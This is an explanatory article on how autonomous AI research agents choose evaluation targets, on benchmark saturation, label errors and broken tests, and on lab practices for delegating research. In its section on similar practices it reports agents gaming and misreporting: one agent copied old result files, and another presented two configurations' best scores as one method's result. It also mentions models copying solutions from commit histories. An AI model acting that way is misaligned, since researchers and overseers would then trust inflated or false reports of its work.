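# Benchmark chasing and the choice of saturated evaluation targets by autonomous research agents

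## Research agents, benchmarks and who sets the goal

An autonomous research agent is an AI system that carries out several stages of a scientific study with little or no human help. It may propose an idea, write the code, run the experiments, analyse the results and draft a paper. Today's agents run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which developers connect to tools for searching the literature and executing programs. The ambition predates these models, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) traces it to a "Robot Scientist" that automated the cycle of hypothesis, experiment and interpretation in yeast genomics two decades ago. The paper counts a system as a research agent if it handles at least one stage and chooses its own next action within that stage. The stricter definition, which requires several stages in a row, is more useful for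 questions about goals, because a system that only runs experiments gets its goal from someone else.

The best-documented research agents study machine learning, where outsiders can in principle inspect the code, data and results. Studies in this field usually report their results as scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed dataset or set of tasks with a scoring rule. An agent that chooses its own benchmark may pick one where a higher score is easy to show even though the gain would answer no open question, a practice called benchmark chasing.

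### A benchmark in miniature

A benchmark could consist of 10,000 film reviews, each labelled favourable or unfavourable, and a rule for scoring how well a program predicts the labels from the text. The scoring rule is called the metric, and the obvious one here is accuracy, the percentage of reviews that the program labels correctly.

The benchmark's makers split the reviews into three parts. A program learns from the training set of, say, 8,000 reviews. Researchers then compare versions of the program on another 1,000, the validation set (sometimes called the development set). The last 1,000 form the test set, which nobody should use until the final measurement. The test set is needed because choosing a version is also a way of fitting the data. A researcher who tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the highest validation score has partly picked the version that happened to suit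 those 1,000 reviews, so the score overstates how well it works on new ones. The test set avoids this bias as long as nobody uses its results to choose again.

A score also has to be compared with other scores. A simple method that only counts words might label 88% of the test reviews correctly, which gives a baseline, a reference score for judging more elaborate methods. The best published result, say 93.5%, is the state of the art (SOTA) and tops the leaderboard, a public table that ranks methods by score. A new method with 93.8% would take first place by getting three more reviews right out of 1,000. A benchmark is saturated when the remaining room for improvement is no longer clearly larger than the differences that luck can produce.

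A study's evaluation target is the benchmark and metric chosen to show its result. Changing either one changes the target, sometimes drastically. For example, if 95 of every 100 reviews in a collection are favourable, a program that labels every review favourable has 95% accuracy. The same program scores zero on another sensible metric, the share of unfavourable reviews it catches.

Benchmarks for research agents have the same parts. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes MLE-bench, which packages 75 contests from Kaggle, a machine-learning competition website. The agent gets a description and data, trains models and submits predictions to a grader that holds a hidden test set. The grader's result is converted into medals using score thresholds from the original leaderboards. The medals are approximate because many of the hidden tests come from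 a new split of the old training data. In MLRC-Bench, which draws on seven research competitions, the agent edits code in a protected repository and selects a version by its development score before that version is run on the hidden test. The final score measures improvement relative to a baseline and to human solutions, and it can be negative.

### One run, from idea to self-review

Imagine that a researcher asks an agent whether training on misspelt text helps a small language model cope with spelling mistakes.

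The agent starts by reading papers and turning the question into a testable claim. This step partly determines the target, before anybody has named a dataset. For example, the agent could answer the question by testing whether training on misspelt text reduces errors on misspelt reviews, but not by testing whether it raises the score on the film-review benchmark, even though both claims seem relevant.

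The agent must then choose a dataset and metric, which have been left open. The ideal data would be reviews containing mistakes that real people make, but such a collection may not exist. The film-review benchmark downloads in a minute and comes with a leaderboard, so an agent with one graphics processor and a deadline has the same practical reasons to use it as a graduate student would.

Then the agent writes code, runs a baseline, runs its own method, repairs bugs and tries variants. Say the method does nothing for misspelt text but happens to reach 93.8% on the ordinary test set. The agent can report the failure, change the method, or change the target and call the experiment a success. Retreat at this stage is common enough that it turned up in both main runs of an experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. Each agent had six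 days for one research question, and each abandoned its most ambitious research targets within the first ten hours. (Giving up an ambitious aim is a wider thing than swapping a benchmark, and sometimes it is the right call.)

The agent then selects a few of its many runs for the paper. The MLE-bench figures that Zhang and colleagues quote for o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, show how much this selection can affect results. The model reached a medal threshold in 16.9% of single attempts, but when it made eight attempts at each competition, at least one reached the threshold 34.1% of the time. A reader who sees only the best attempt will therefore overrate the model unless the paper gives the number of attempts. Similarly, an agent that tries its method on eight datasets and reports only the one where it won has chosen its target after seeing the results.

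Outsiders often cannot check for this. Ding and colleagues examined 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices, and a trace is the log of what the agent did. Without the trace, outsiders cannot tell whether the agent picked its target on the first day or the last. These rates are rough, because the sample is small and five of its systems belong to neighbouring fields such as chemistry.

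The agent can also swap goals while writing the paper, without running a new experiment. It can move the spelling question to the discussion section and put the 0.3-point gain in the title.

The last stage is self-review, in which the agent or another model in its pipeline scores the draft and provides comments that shape the next revision. A comment that the draft lacks a comparison on a standard benchmark can lead the agent to reconsider its choice of dataset, but comments can also have little effect. In the runs that Kirgis and colleagues studied, dozens of rounds of self-review never produced an acceptance. The reviews identified many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing findings.

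### Who fixes the metric, and who fixes the question

How many of these openings exist depends on what a person has settled before the run begins.

In most tests of research agents, a person fixes the metric. Examples include MLE-bench; RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering problems on which 61 human experts also made eight-hour attempts; and Autoresearch, a 2026 project by Andrej Karpathy in which an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small model against a fixed objective. The agent may overfit or cheat, but it cannot pick an unimportant target, because the designers have already chosen the target. This makes evaluation cheap and repeatable. Kirgis and colleagues object that it leaves out a large part of research, because agents cannot "hill-climb" (improve a score in small steps) to a good set of hypotheses or to a decision about what evidence would settle a question.

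Their own experiment gave the agent slightly more control. People set the question, and the agent had to work out which data and measurements would answer it. The questions came from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 received the question, six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate budget for computing. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as if they were conference submissions and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

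The agents completed all of the engineering without help, and the directions they proposed closely resembled those of the human authors. But they tested these sensible hypotheses on small datasets that they had put together by hand or generated artificially, and the human authors complained of unprincipled choices of data and experiments. The main weakness was therefore the choice of what to measure on, but it differed from benchmark chasing because the agents claimed no leaderboard win and instead reported negative results from tests too small to support them. The study covered only two papers, and its graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, so it is too limited to establish how common this is. A repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures.

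A person can also let the agent choose the research question. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing, with their code, but no research gap, direction or hypothesis. Each model proposed five small experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of several instances. Before any experiment ran, the model had to name a hypothesis, a statistic and a threshold that the statistic would have to pass. A separate model then ran all 415 proposed experiments.

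This design exposes the choice of pass mark, which fixed-metric tests hide. For one of the papers, four proposals tested the same idea, that a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of equal size. All three AI reviewers read all four results as support for it. Three of these proposals required a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth required 8 and failed.

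GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, both from OpenAI, mostly required one end of a confidence interval (the range of values that the data leave plausible) to clear the threshold, while the other models usually required only the best estimate to clear it. Overall, among experiments that the AI auditors judged sound, the two OpenAI models met their own criterion 25% of the time, compared with 52% for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Some of that gap probably reflects bolder proposals, since Astra and Sol also produced most of the less obvious ideas, which passed less often. But an agent that chooses its own success criterion can also raise its success rate by choosing a weaker one, without learning anything more.

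Even in this kind of test, agents rarely have full freedom to choose their goal. Kanke's agents started from a paper, which considerably narrowed their choices. AI Scientist-v2, a Sakana system that generates, runs and writes up its own studies, produced papers for a conference workshop, which already had a theme and a format. One of three submissions scored above the acceptance threshold, and the system's makers withdrew it, as they had agreed to beforehand.

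### How far laboratories let agents choose

In working laboratories, people are still at the top of this hierarchy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, stated that people set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The same post announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", defined as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each workday of human labour. OpenAI sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research, from "Decide" (what to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources) through design, building, running and analysis to communication. High-level planning made up a minimal share. Share of output is a crude measure of who sets priorities, since the decision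 to spend a month on something may take a single sentence, but the result agrees with the company's statement.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risks from agents inside four frontier laboratories in 2026. According to Kanke, METR saw no sign that any of the four left its research agenda or its budget to agents. This doesn't prove that none did, but a laboratory that had handed its agenda to agents would have trouble hiding it from assessors with inside access.

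One figure seems to point the other way. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's own figure for September. But Claude could lead work that someone else assigned, and the figure does not measure how often Claude chose the question. METR spent eleven weeks looking into Anthropic's research in the autumn. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that human researchers were still in control and that much of the acceleration came from their use of AI as a research assistant, with "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, read the conclusion the same way. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that METR thinks AI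 cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers have to take some of this on trust, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Scientists elsewhere also seem to keep the choice of question largely to themselves. Anthropic classified about 207,000 research sessions with its products from August and September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a Chinese news report on the study, developing ideas and hypotheses accounted for 4.2% of sessions in the general Claude products and 2.1% in Claude Code, the programming tool. Researchers spend about 7.1% of their working time on it. Data analysis accounted for a larger share of sessions (33.7% and 48.1%, respectively) than of working time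 (27.6%). The comparison is loose because it sets shares of sessions against shares of hours, and most of these sessions probably involved a person at the keyboard rather than a strictly autonomous agent.

An agent can still choose the dataset for an evaluation when a manager has set the priority and a researcher has handed over a well-defined question. In OpenAI's scheme, picking a benchmark for an experiment fits more naturally under "Design", the phase for research ideas and engineering specifications, than under "Decide". Over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention, but OpenAI does not break those interventions down by whether they corrected a bug or a choice of what to measure. It also reports that its researchers are delegating higher-level and longer tasks more often than they did in January.

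## When a benchmark is saturated

An agent that picks its own benchmark needs to know whether the benchmark can still show an improvement. This depends on the benchmark's headroom and its noise floor. The headroom is the difference between the best current score and the highest score the benchmark can meaningfully record. The noise floor is the smallest score difference that a researcher can tell from chance, given the size of the test set and the variation between training runs. A benchmark is saturated for a group of systems when its headroom is no longer clearly larger than its noise floor.

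If the best published program scores 99.0% on a test set of 10,000 images, it makes 100 mistakes according to the answer key. But if about 0.5% of the images have wrong labels, a program that recognised every image correctly would still be marked wrong on about 50 of them and score about 99.5%. The headroom is therefore about 50 images rather than 100.

The standard error of a score is roughly how much the score would change if the benchmark used a different 10,000 images of the same kind. For an accuracy p on n images, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 0.10 percentage points when accuracy is 99.0% on 10,000 images. A new method that scores 99.1% classifies ten more images correctly, a gain of about one standard error.

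This comparison is too crude, because both programs were tested on the same images and much of the luck affected both. McNemar's test ignores the images on which the two programs agree and checks whether their disagreements split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Suppose they disagree on 60 images, with the new program right on 35 and the old one on 25. The test statistic is (35 − 25)²/60, or 1.67, which gives a p-value of about 0.20, meaning that two equally good programs would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. An exact version of the test gives about 0.25. The split would have to reach 38 to 22, a gain of 16 images, for the same formula to give a p-value below 0.05.

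Training also adds noise, since the same program trained twice with different random seeds usually gets slightly different scores. If these scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 0.14 points, and a gap has to reach about 0.28 points, or 28 images, to stand out from this noise. The headroom is only 50 images, so this benchmark has room for perhaps one convincing improvement. Averaging ten runs of each method would reduce the training noise to about a third, but the uncertainty from having only 10,000 images would remain.

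### Wrong labels

The 0.5% in this example is realistic. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined ten widely used test sets for labeling mistakes. An algorithm flagged items with suspicious labels, and five crowd workers reviewed each one (or each in a sample, for the two largest sets). An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with its label. About half of the flagged items failed this check, and the average error rate across the test sets was at least 3.3%.

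| Test set | Content | Items | Errors found | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10,000 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 10,000 | 54 | 0.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 25,000 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 50,000 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 categories | 10,000 | 585 | 5.85% |

These rates are lower bounds, because people checked only what the algorithm had flagged. When experts looked at 1,000 random unflagged ImageNet pictures, they found problems with 16% of the labels. Northcutt and colleagues therefore put the true rate for ImageNet closer to 20%.

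The ceiling is above 80%, because an ambiguous picture lowers it by less than a mislabeled one does. Most of the additional problems were pictures that fit two categories at once, and a program that picks one of two correct labels will match the answer key some of the time. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures had a clearly better label.

Even a plainly wrong label doesn't set a hard limit on scores, because a program can learn to make the same mistakes as the labellers. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image-recognition models on the ImageNet pictures that had a clear correction. NASNet, a large model, came first against the original wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. Corrections barely changed the ranking on the full test set, so the wrong labels had not distorted the overall comparison of models. But they matter much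 more when scores are close to the ceiling. In the example with 10,000 images, a program could score 99.7%, which would mean it had learned some of the labellers' errors.

### Broken tests

Programming benchmarks can go wrong in more ways. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects. A model is given a problem description and the project's code, writes a fix, and passes if the fix passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that o3, an older OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Most were tests that required details missing from the description, such as a particular function name. Other tests checked for features the description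 didn't mention. One task described a single fault, but the original programmers had fixed three at once and the tests covered all three.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had already struggled with, and amounts to 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and all the rest were sound, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, with a standard error of about 1.8 points, so about 13 more tasks would have been left to solve.

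However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from the software's later history. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or specific details of the description for at least some tasks. On this benchmark too, a score can exceed the ceiling, and the excess measures how much of the benchmark the model saw in training.

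OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew the recommendation within months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI's overall estimate was that 30% of the tasks were broken. This looks inconsistent with the best pass rate, which was already 80.3%, because pass rates should not exceed 70% if 30% of the tasks are impossible.

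Part of the explanation is that "broken" covers faults that raise scores as well as faults that lower them. Some tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes, and the engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Models can also pass a faulty task without solving it. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set and counts only unsolvable tasks, which make up 15–24%. The ceiling would then be between 76% and 85%, and the best score falls inside that range. This is one person's count, but counting only unsolvable tasks is more useful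 for estimating headroom.

### The best of twenty equal methods

So far the noise has been the same for both methods. Choosing among many results makes it favour the new one.

Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants of a method on the 10,000 images. All 20 have the same true accuracy as the old program, 99.0%, and their scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. If the variation follows a bell curve and the runs are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the true accuracy. The expected best score is therefore about 99.19%, an apparent gain of 19 images even though no variant is better than the old program. With two variants, the best score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the true accuracy, with ten it is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51. The gap grows slowly, but an agent that runs experiments all night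 can easily try many variants.

McNemar's test doesn't correct for this selection, because it assumes that nobody picked the variant for its high score. A lead of 19 images could come from 61 disagreements split 40 to 21, which gives a p-value of about 0.015 and looks like solid evidence. Research agents that select by test score skip both of the usual remedies, which are to choose the variant on validation data or to retrain the winner several times and report the new average. In this case, that average would fall back to about 99.0%.

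The same effect complicates experiments with small test sets. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents improve a smaller language model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on six benchmarks by repeatedly designing new training data for it. In 14 of the 24 agent-benchmark pairs, the agent later beat the score of its first valid attempt. Of the searches that continued after reaching their best score, 78% ended with a lower score and the rest ended with the same score.

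Meng and colleagues conclude that agents can make useful discoveries but don't learn reliably from feedback. They may be right, but chance would produce some of the same pattern. The evaluation used only 100 items for four of the six benchmarks, and a score near 50% on 100 items has a standard error of 5 points. If an agent made three equally good attempts, at least one of the later two would beat the first about two-thirds of the time. Scores that follow the highest of several noisy ones will also mostly be lower. This objection applies to gains of a few points but not to large ones.

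### Cases that test the definition

Saturation depends on which systems are under study. SWE-bench Verified is of little use for comparing the strongest models, but a researcher trying to improve a much weaker one may have 40 or 50 points of headroom on the same tasks. Saturation by frontier models doesn't make the benchmark a mistaken choice for that researcher. It still has broken tests, though, and noise may hide small improvements. If two versions of the model disagree on 20 tasks in a subset of 100, a net gain of about ten tasks is needed for statistical significance under McNemar's test.

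A benchmark can also be saturated at a low score. Suppose 60 of a benchmark's 100 problems have wrong answers in the key, and the best score is 38%. The benchmark appears to have 62 points of headroom but has only two. A similar problem can arise whenever developers build a "hard" version of a benchmark from the items that current models fail, because models also fail items with broken tests. The SWE-bench Verified audit concentrated on items that models failed, and more than half of those it examined were flawed.

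But scores can get stuck because of the models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark stagnated when nobody can distinguish the top models statistically, and saturated only when their scores are also close to its ceiling. A new kind of model can end stagnation. FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI, came close to an example in October 2025. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that 32 runs of GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, had solved 14 that no other model had. More attempts with GPT-5 had almost stopped helping, but using a different tool still made a difference. A researcher can't tell from flat scores which of the two situations applies, so somebody has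 to read the items.

In a third kind of case, the scores have converged but the systems still differ in other ways. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied on its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, although Astra used about 27,000 output tokens (fragments of words) per task and Fable 78,000. The index is far from saturated, but systems that tie at a benchmark's ceiling can differ in the same way. A study of how little computation a system needs to reach 99% on the image benchmark would therefore still have a good evaluation target. Systems can also differ in robustness. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) points out that models with "superhuman" scores on question-answering leaderboards often fail dramatically on inputs unlike those in the benchmark. Saturation is thus a property of a dataset together with a metric,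 and changing the metric can make an old dataset useful again.

### How fast benchmarks fill up

Akhtar and colleagues made the broadest attempt to measure saturation, covering 60 text benchmarks for language models. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the highest and fifth-highest scores by the gap's standard error to get a ratio R. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), is close to 1 when the gap is much smaller than its standard error and close to 0 when the gap is several times larger. They found high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7, in 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

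This count depends heavily on one setting. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of test items with its square root, so that 10,000 images count as 100, to keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results. If the top five programs in the image example score between 98.5% and 99.0%, the index is just over 0.90, in the highest of the study's five bands. With the actual number of images, it would be below 0.0001, in the lowest. When Akhtar and colleagues used the actual number of test items, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, though their order remained similar, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The study is therefore better evidence of how saturated benchmarks are relative to each other than of how many are saturated. The index also leaves out the distance to the ceiling, so some of the 29 may have only stagnated.

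A benchmark's age makes little difference to whether it is saturated. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were saturated by this measure, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant. If the index is roughly right, many benchmarks stop distinguishing the best models from one another within two years of release. Benchmarks with larger test sets were less saturated, partly because the index's formula gives them lower saturation scores. Those with hidden test sets did no better than those with public ones, but the sample included only four hidden test sets.

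After controlling for age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant association between a benchmark's saturation and its popularity, measured by either citations or appearances in developers' reports. With 60 benchmarks, a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected.

Researchers are likely to crowd onto a few datasets. Wohnig and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers see making and documenting datasets as lower-status work than inventing models, so they often reuse existing data without much thought about its context. Sharing datasets also makes scores comparable. Developers of frontier models have many benchmarks to choose from, and the 61 reports from 2022 to 2025 that Akhtar and colleagues reviewed used 190 of them. Even so, SWE-bench Verified became a standard entry in announcements of new models. The best pass rate on its recommended successor, SWE-bench Pro, rose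 from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, was saturated in about 14 months. It launched in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, some of which could take a specialist weeks, and the best score at the time was about 5%. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (12 September 2026), a Chinese news report, announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last of the problems that no AI had solved before and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score as 98% (97.6% before rounding).

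The scores at the start and end of this rise come from different versions of the test. The first known faults were small. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch found a grading error in one Tier 4 problem and a wording mistake in another, and adjusted several models' scores. An AI-assisted review later flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems, according to a notice of 11 May in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final figure at 42% and describes the corrected version of 12 June, for which Epoch repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 43.

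If all 19 of those problems had been impossible to get right, the highest possible score on the original set would have been 62%, and nobody would have noticed while the best score was 5%. But the corrections can't account for most of the rise. The leader at launch had solved two or three problems, and even if it missed the 12 repaired problems only because of their errors, it would have scored little more than a third on the corrected set.

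On a test this small, even large differences in score can be noise. GPT-5 Pro once held the record with 13%, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* noted that its lead over Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was a single problem and not statistically significant. A later record-holder, GPT-5.4 Pro, reached 38%. OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems then in use, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 25% of those problems and 55% of the rest. The 30-point difference is the reverse of the pattern expected if access had helped, but it was not statistically significant either.

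The corrected set has 43 problems, two of which are public, and the scores cover the other 41. Astra's 97.6% means it solved 40 of them. Claude Fable 5.1's 87.8%, which the software company Vellum quotes from OpenAI's table, means it solved 36. Astra's lead of almost ten points is therefore four problems. Even if Astra solved every problem that Fable did, an exact McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.125. The benchmark could show that both models were vastly better than those of 2025, but it could not reliably rank them, even before Astra solved the final problem.

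Greg Burnham of Epoch had already dismissed classic reasoning benchmarks in May. Epoch AI's *AI in math* summarises his advice for their successors, which was to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only tasks, short tasks, easy grading, and questions on which human experts still do better. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, which Epoch released in September, seems to give up the last one, since all 68 of its conjectures were still open in August. An AI has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The benchmark therefore leaves room for improvement again, but a lead of two problems to none could easily be due to chance, and nobody knows how many of the conjectures are solvable at all.

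## Benchmark chasing and productive work on a fixed metric

Benchmark chasing is a decision about what to study, unlike saturation, which is a property of the benchmark itself. An agent is chasing a benchmark when it chooses or keeps a research goal because pursuing it can produce a higher score, even though the gain would answer no open question. The agent in the spelling example does this when it gives up on misspelt text and puts its 93.8% score in the title, because getting three more ordinary reviews right answers no open question.

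Benchmark chasing can also happen on an unsaturated benchmark. If researchers already know that larger models score higher on a dataset, an agent can gain ten points by switching to a larger model without teaching them anything. The definition is hard to apply because it depends on the agent's reason for its choice, which outsiders can rarely observe. But they can check whether the gain bears on a question and whether the agent dropped a more informative goal to get it.

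Leech, Vazquez and colleagues (2024), in *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning*, list 44 practices that can make a reported score misleading. The closest to benchmark chasing is "benchmark hacking", which covers choosing easy or outdated benchmarks, avoiding very hard ones and reporting only those where a method wins. They think it can happen by accident, and they don't estimate how common it is. Their catalogue is about whether readers can trust a score, so it doesn't cover an agent that reports every run, with error bars and an untouched test set, but works on a gain that nobody needs.

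### Five similar practices

If an agent is assigned a pointless metric to improve, the fault lies with whoever assigned it. Most well-known results from research agents involve assigned metrics, so they can show whether a fixed metric was worth working on but not whether an agent would have picked a good one.

Reporting only favourable benchmarks is a fault in the report, and publishing the missing results would fix it. That would not help a study whose goal was not worth pursuing.

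Overfitting a reused test set produces gains that aren't real. Leech and colleagues call this "over-hyping" when a team keeps tuning after seeing its test results, and "meta-contamination" when a whole field does it by passing designs from paper to paper. A fresh test set would expose such gains, but a gain from benchmark chasing could hold up on one and still be uninformative.

Tampering with the scorer means editing the grading script, writing the desired result into the code or otherwise obtaining a score the method didn't achieve. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) looked for this and related cheating by agents attempting machine-learning research tasks with goals that somebody else had set. One agent copied result files that earlier runs had left on the computer. Another, which had to match pictures with captions in both directions, had one configuration that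 scored 79.0% in the first direction and 0.1% in the second, and another that did the opposite. It reported the two high figures as if one method had achieved both.

Finally, an agent can use an old benchmark as a sanity check without claiming that the score matters. If new code scores 60% on the film reviews, where counting words gets 88%, the code probably has a bug, and finding that out takes a few minutes.

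### The case for shared benchmarks

Machine-learning researchers usually evaluate their own methods, which Leech and colleagues identify as a root cause of inflated results. A shared benchmark reduces researchers' control over the evaluation, because the data, the scoring rule and the scores to beat are already public. Researchers who choose their own baselines often choose weak ones. Leech and colleagues cite a finding that 79% of papers claiming that machine learning beats numerical solvers for partial differential equations used a weak baseline.

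The usual alternative to measurement is human judgment, which is also noisy. In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and Kirgis and colleagues report that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. In *AIRS-Bench*, Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues (2026) describe rapid progress in machine learning as largely benchmark-driven and argue that the strain on human reviewing makes robust evaluations more important.

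Benchmarks have also been better at ranking methods than at predicting their exact scores. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored clearly lower on the new images but mostly kept their order, which suggests that years of competition on the old test sets had rewarded real improvements. The label corrections by Northcutt and colleagues likewise left the overall ImageNet ranking almost unchanged.

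This defence is weaker for language models because their training data may include the test. Leech and colleagues cite Gemini 1.0 Ultra, whose score on a programming benchmark rose from 74.4% to 89.0% after a single exposure to the test. If only one of two models has had this exposure, their ranking can be wrong as well as the scores.

A fixed metric also lets an agent try hundreds of ideas without waiting for a person to judge each one. Whether this produces knowledge depends heavily on the metric.

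### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, searches for better computer programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how it keeps a population of programs that each encode a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator scores the results, and the cycle repeats. The user typically supplies the evaluator.

In mathematics, the score can be exactly what researchers want to improve. If the metric is the number of multiplications a program needs to multiply two matrices, a correct program that needs one fewer than any known program is a new result, whether or not it transfers to other problems. Researchers have also used AlphaEvolve to establish new limits on how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best answer to certain problems, including a version of the travelling-salesman problem. For the practical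 targets that *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists, such as data-centre scheduling and circuit design, the score is nearly as direct a measure of success, provided that the evaluator measures what happens in the real data centre or circuit.

Someone still has to build that evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who worked with AlphaEvolve on mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. They worked out many details of what they wanted only after seeing early results. A fixed metric can therefore be the product of research, and an account that starts with the search will miss much of the work.

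The same problems can later become a benchmark. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type and tests it on AlphaEvolve's problems, where it matched or beat the published results on five of nine. Matching a known result shows that a cheaper, open system can do the same job, which is useful to people who build such systems, but it adds nothing to the mathematics. Whether an agent working on one of these problems is chasing a benchmark depends on whether it claims to contribute to system-building or to mathematics.

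It is hard to say how much AlphaEvolve's successes show about research agents in general. In a July post, METR (2026) pointed out that the size of such contributions is hard to assess relative to human effort, and that reporting is biased towards successes.

### Autoresearch and the NanoGPT speedrun

Karpathy's autoresearch optimizes a metric that nobody values for its own sake. Its agent edits the training code for a small language model, trains the model briefly, and keeps the edit if the model predicts held-out text better. According to the tutorial *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained*, one overnight session of 126 experiments reduced the prediction error by about 2.8%, from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte of text.

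Some of the changes kept this way may just have been lucky, so Karpathy's test of them on a larger model was more informative than the score. Fortune (2026) reports that in a two-day run of 700 experiments the agent found 20 changes that improved training, and that the same 20 made a larger model train 11% faster. The tutorial says the time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80 for a model with 24 layers instead of 12. Changes that only suited the noise in the small runs would be unlikely to speed up the larger model. However, that model was still small by industry standards, and testing all 20 changes together can't show which of them helped.

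The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small model, with 124 million parameters, to a fixed level of prediction error as quickly as possible. In an April post, METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors on the contest's small-model track between May 2024 and March 2026.

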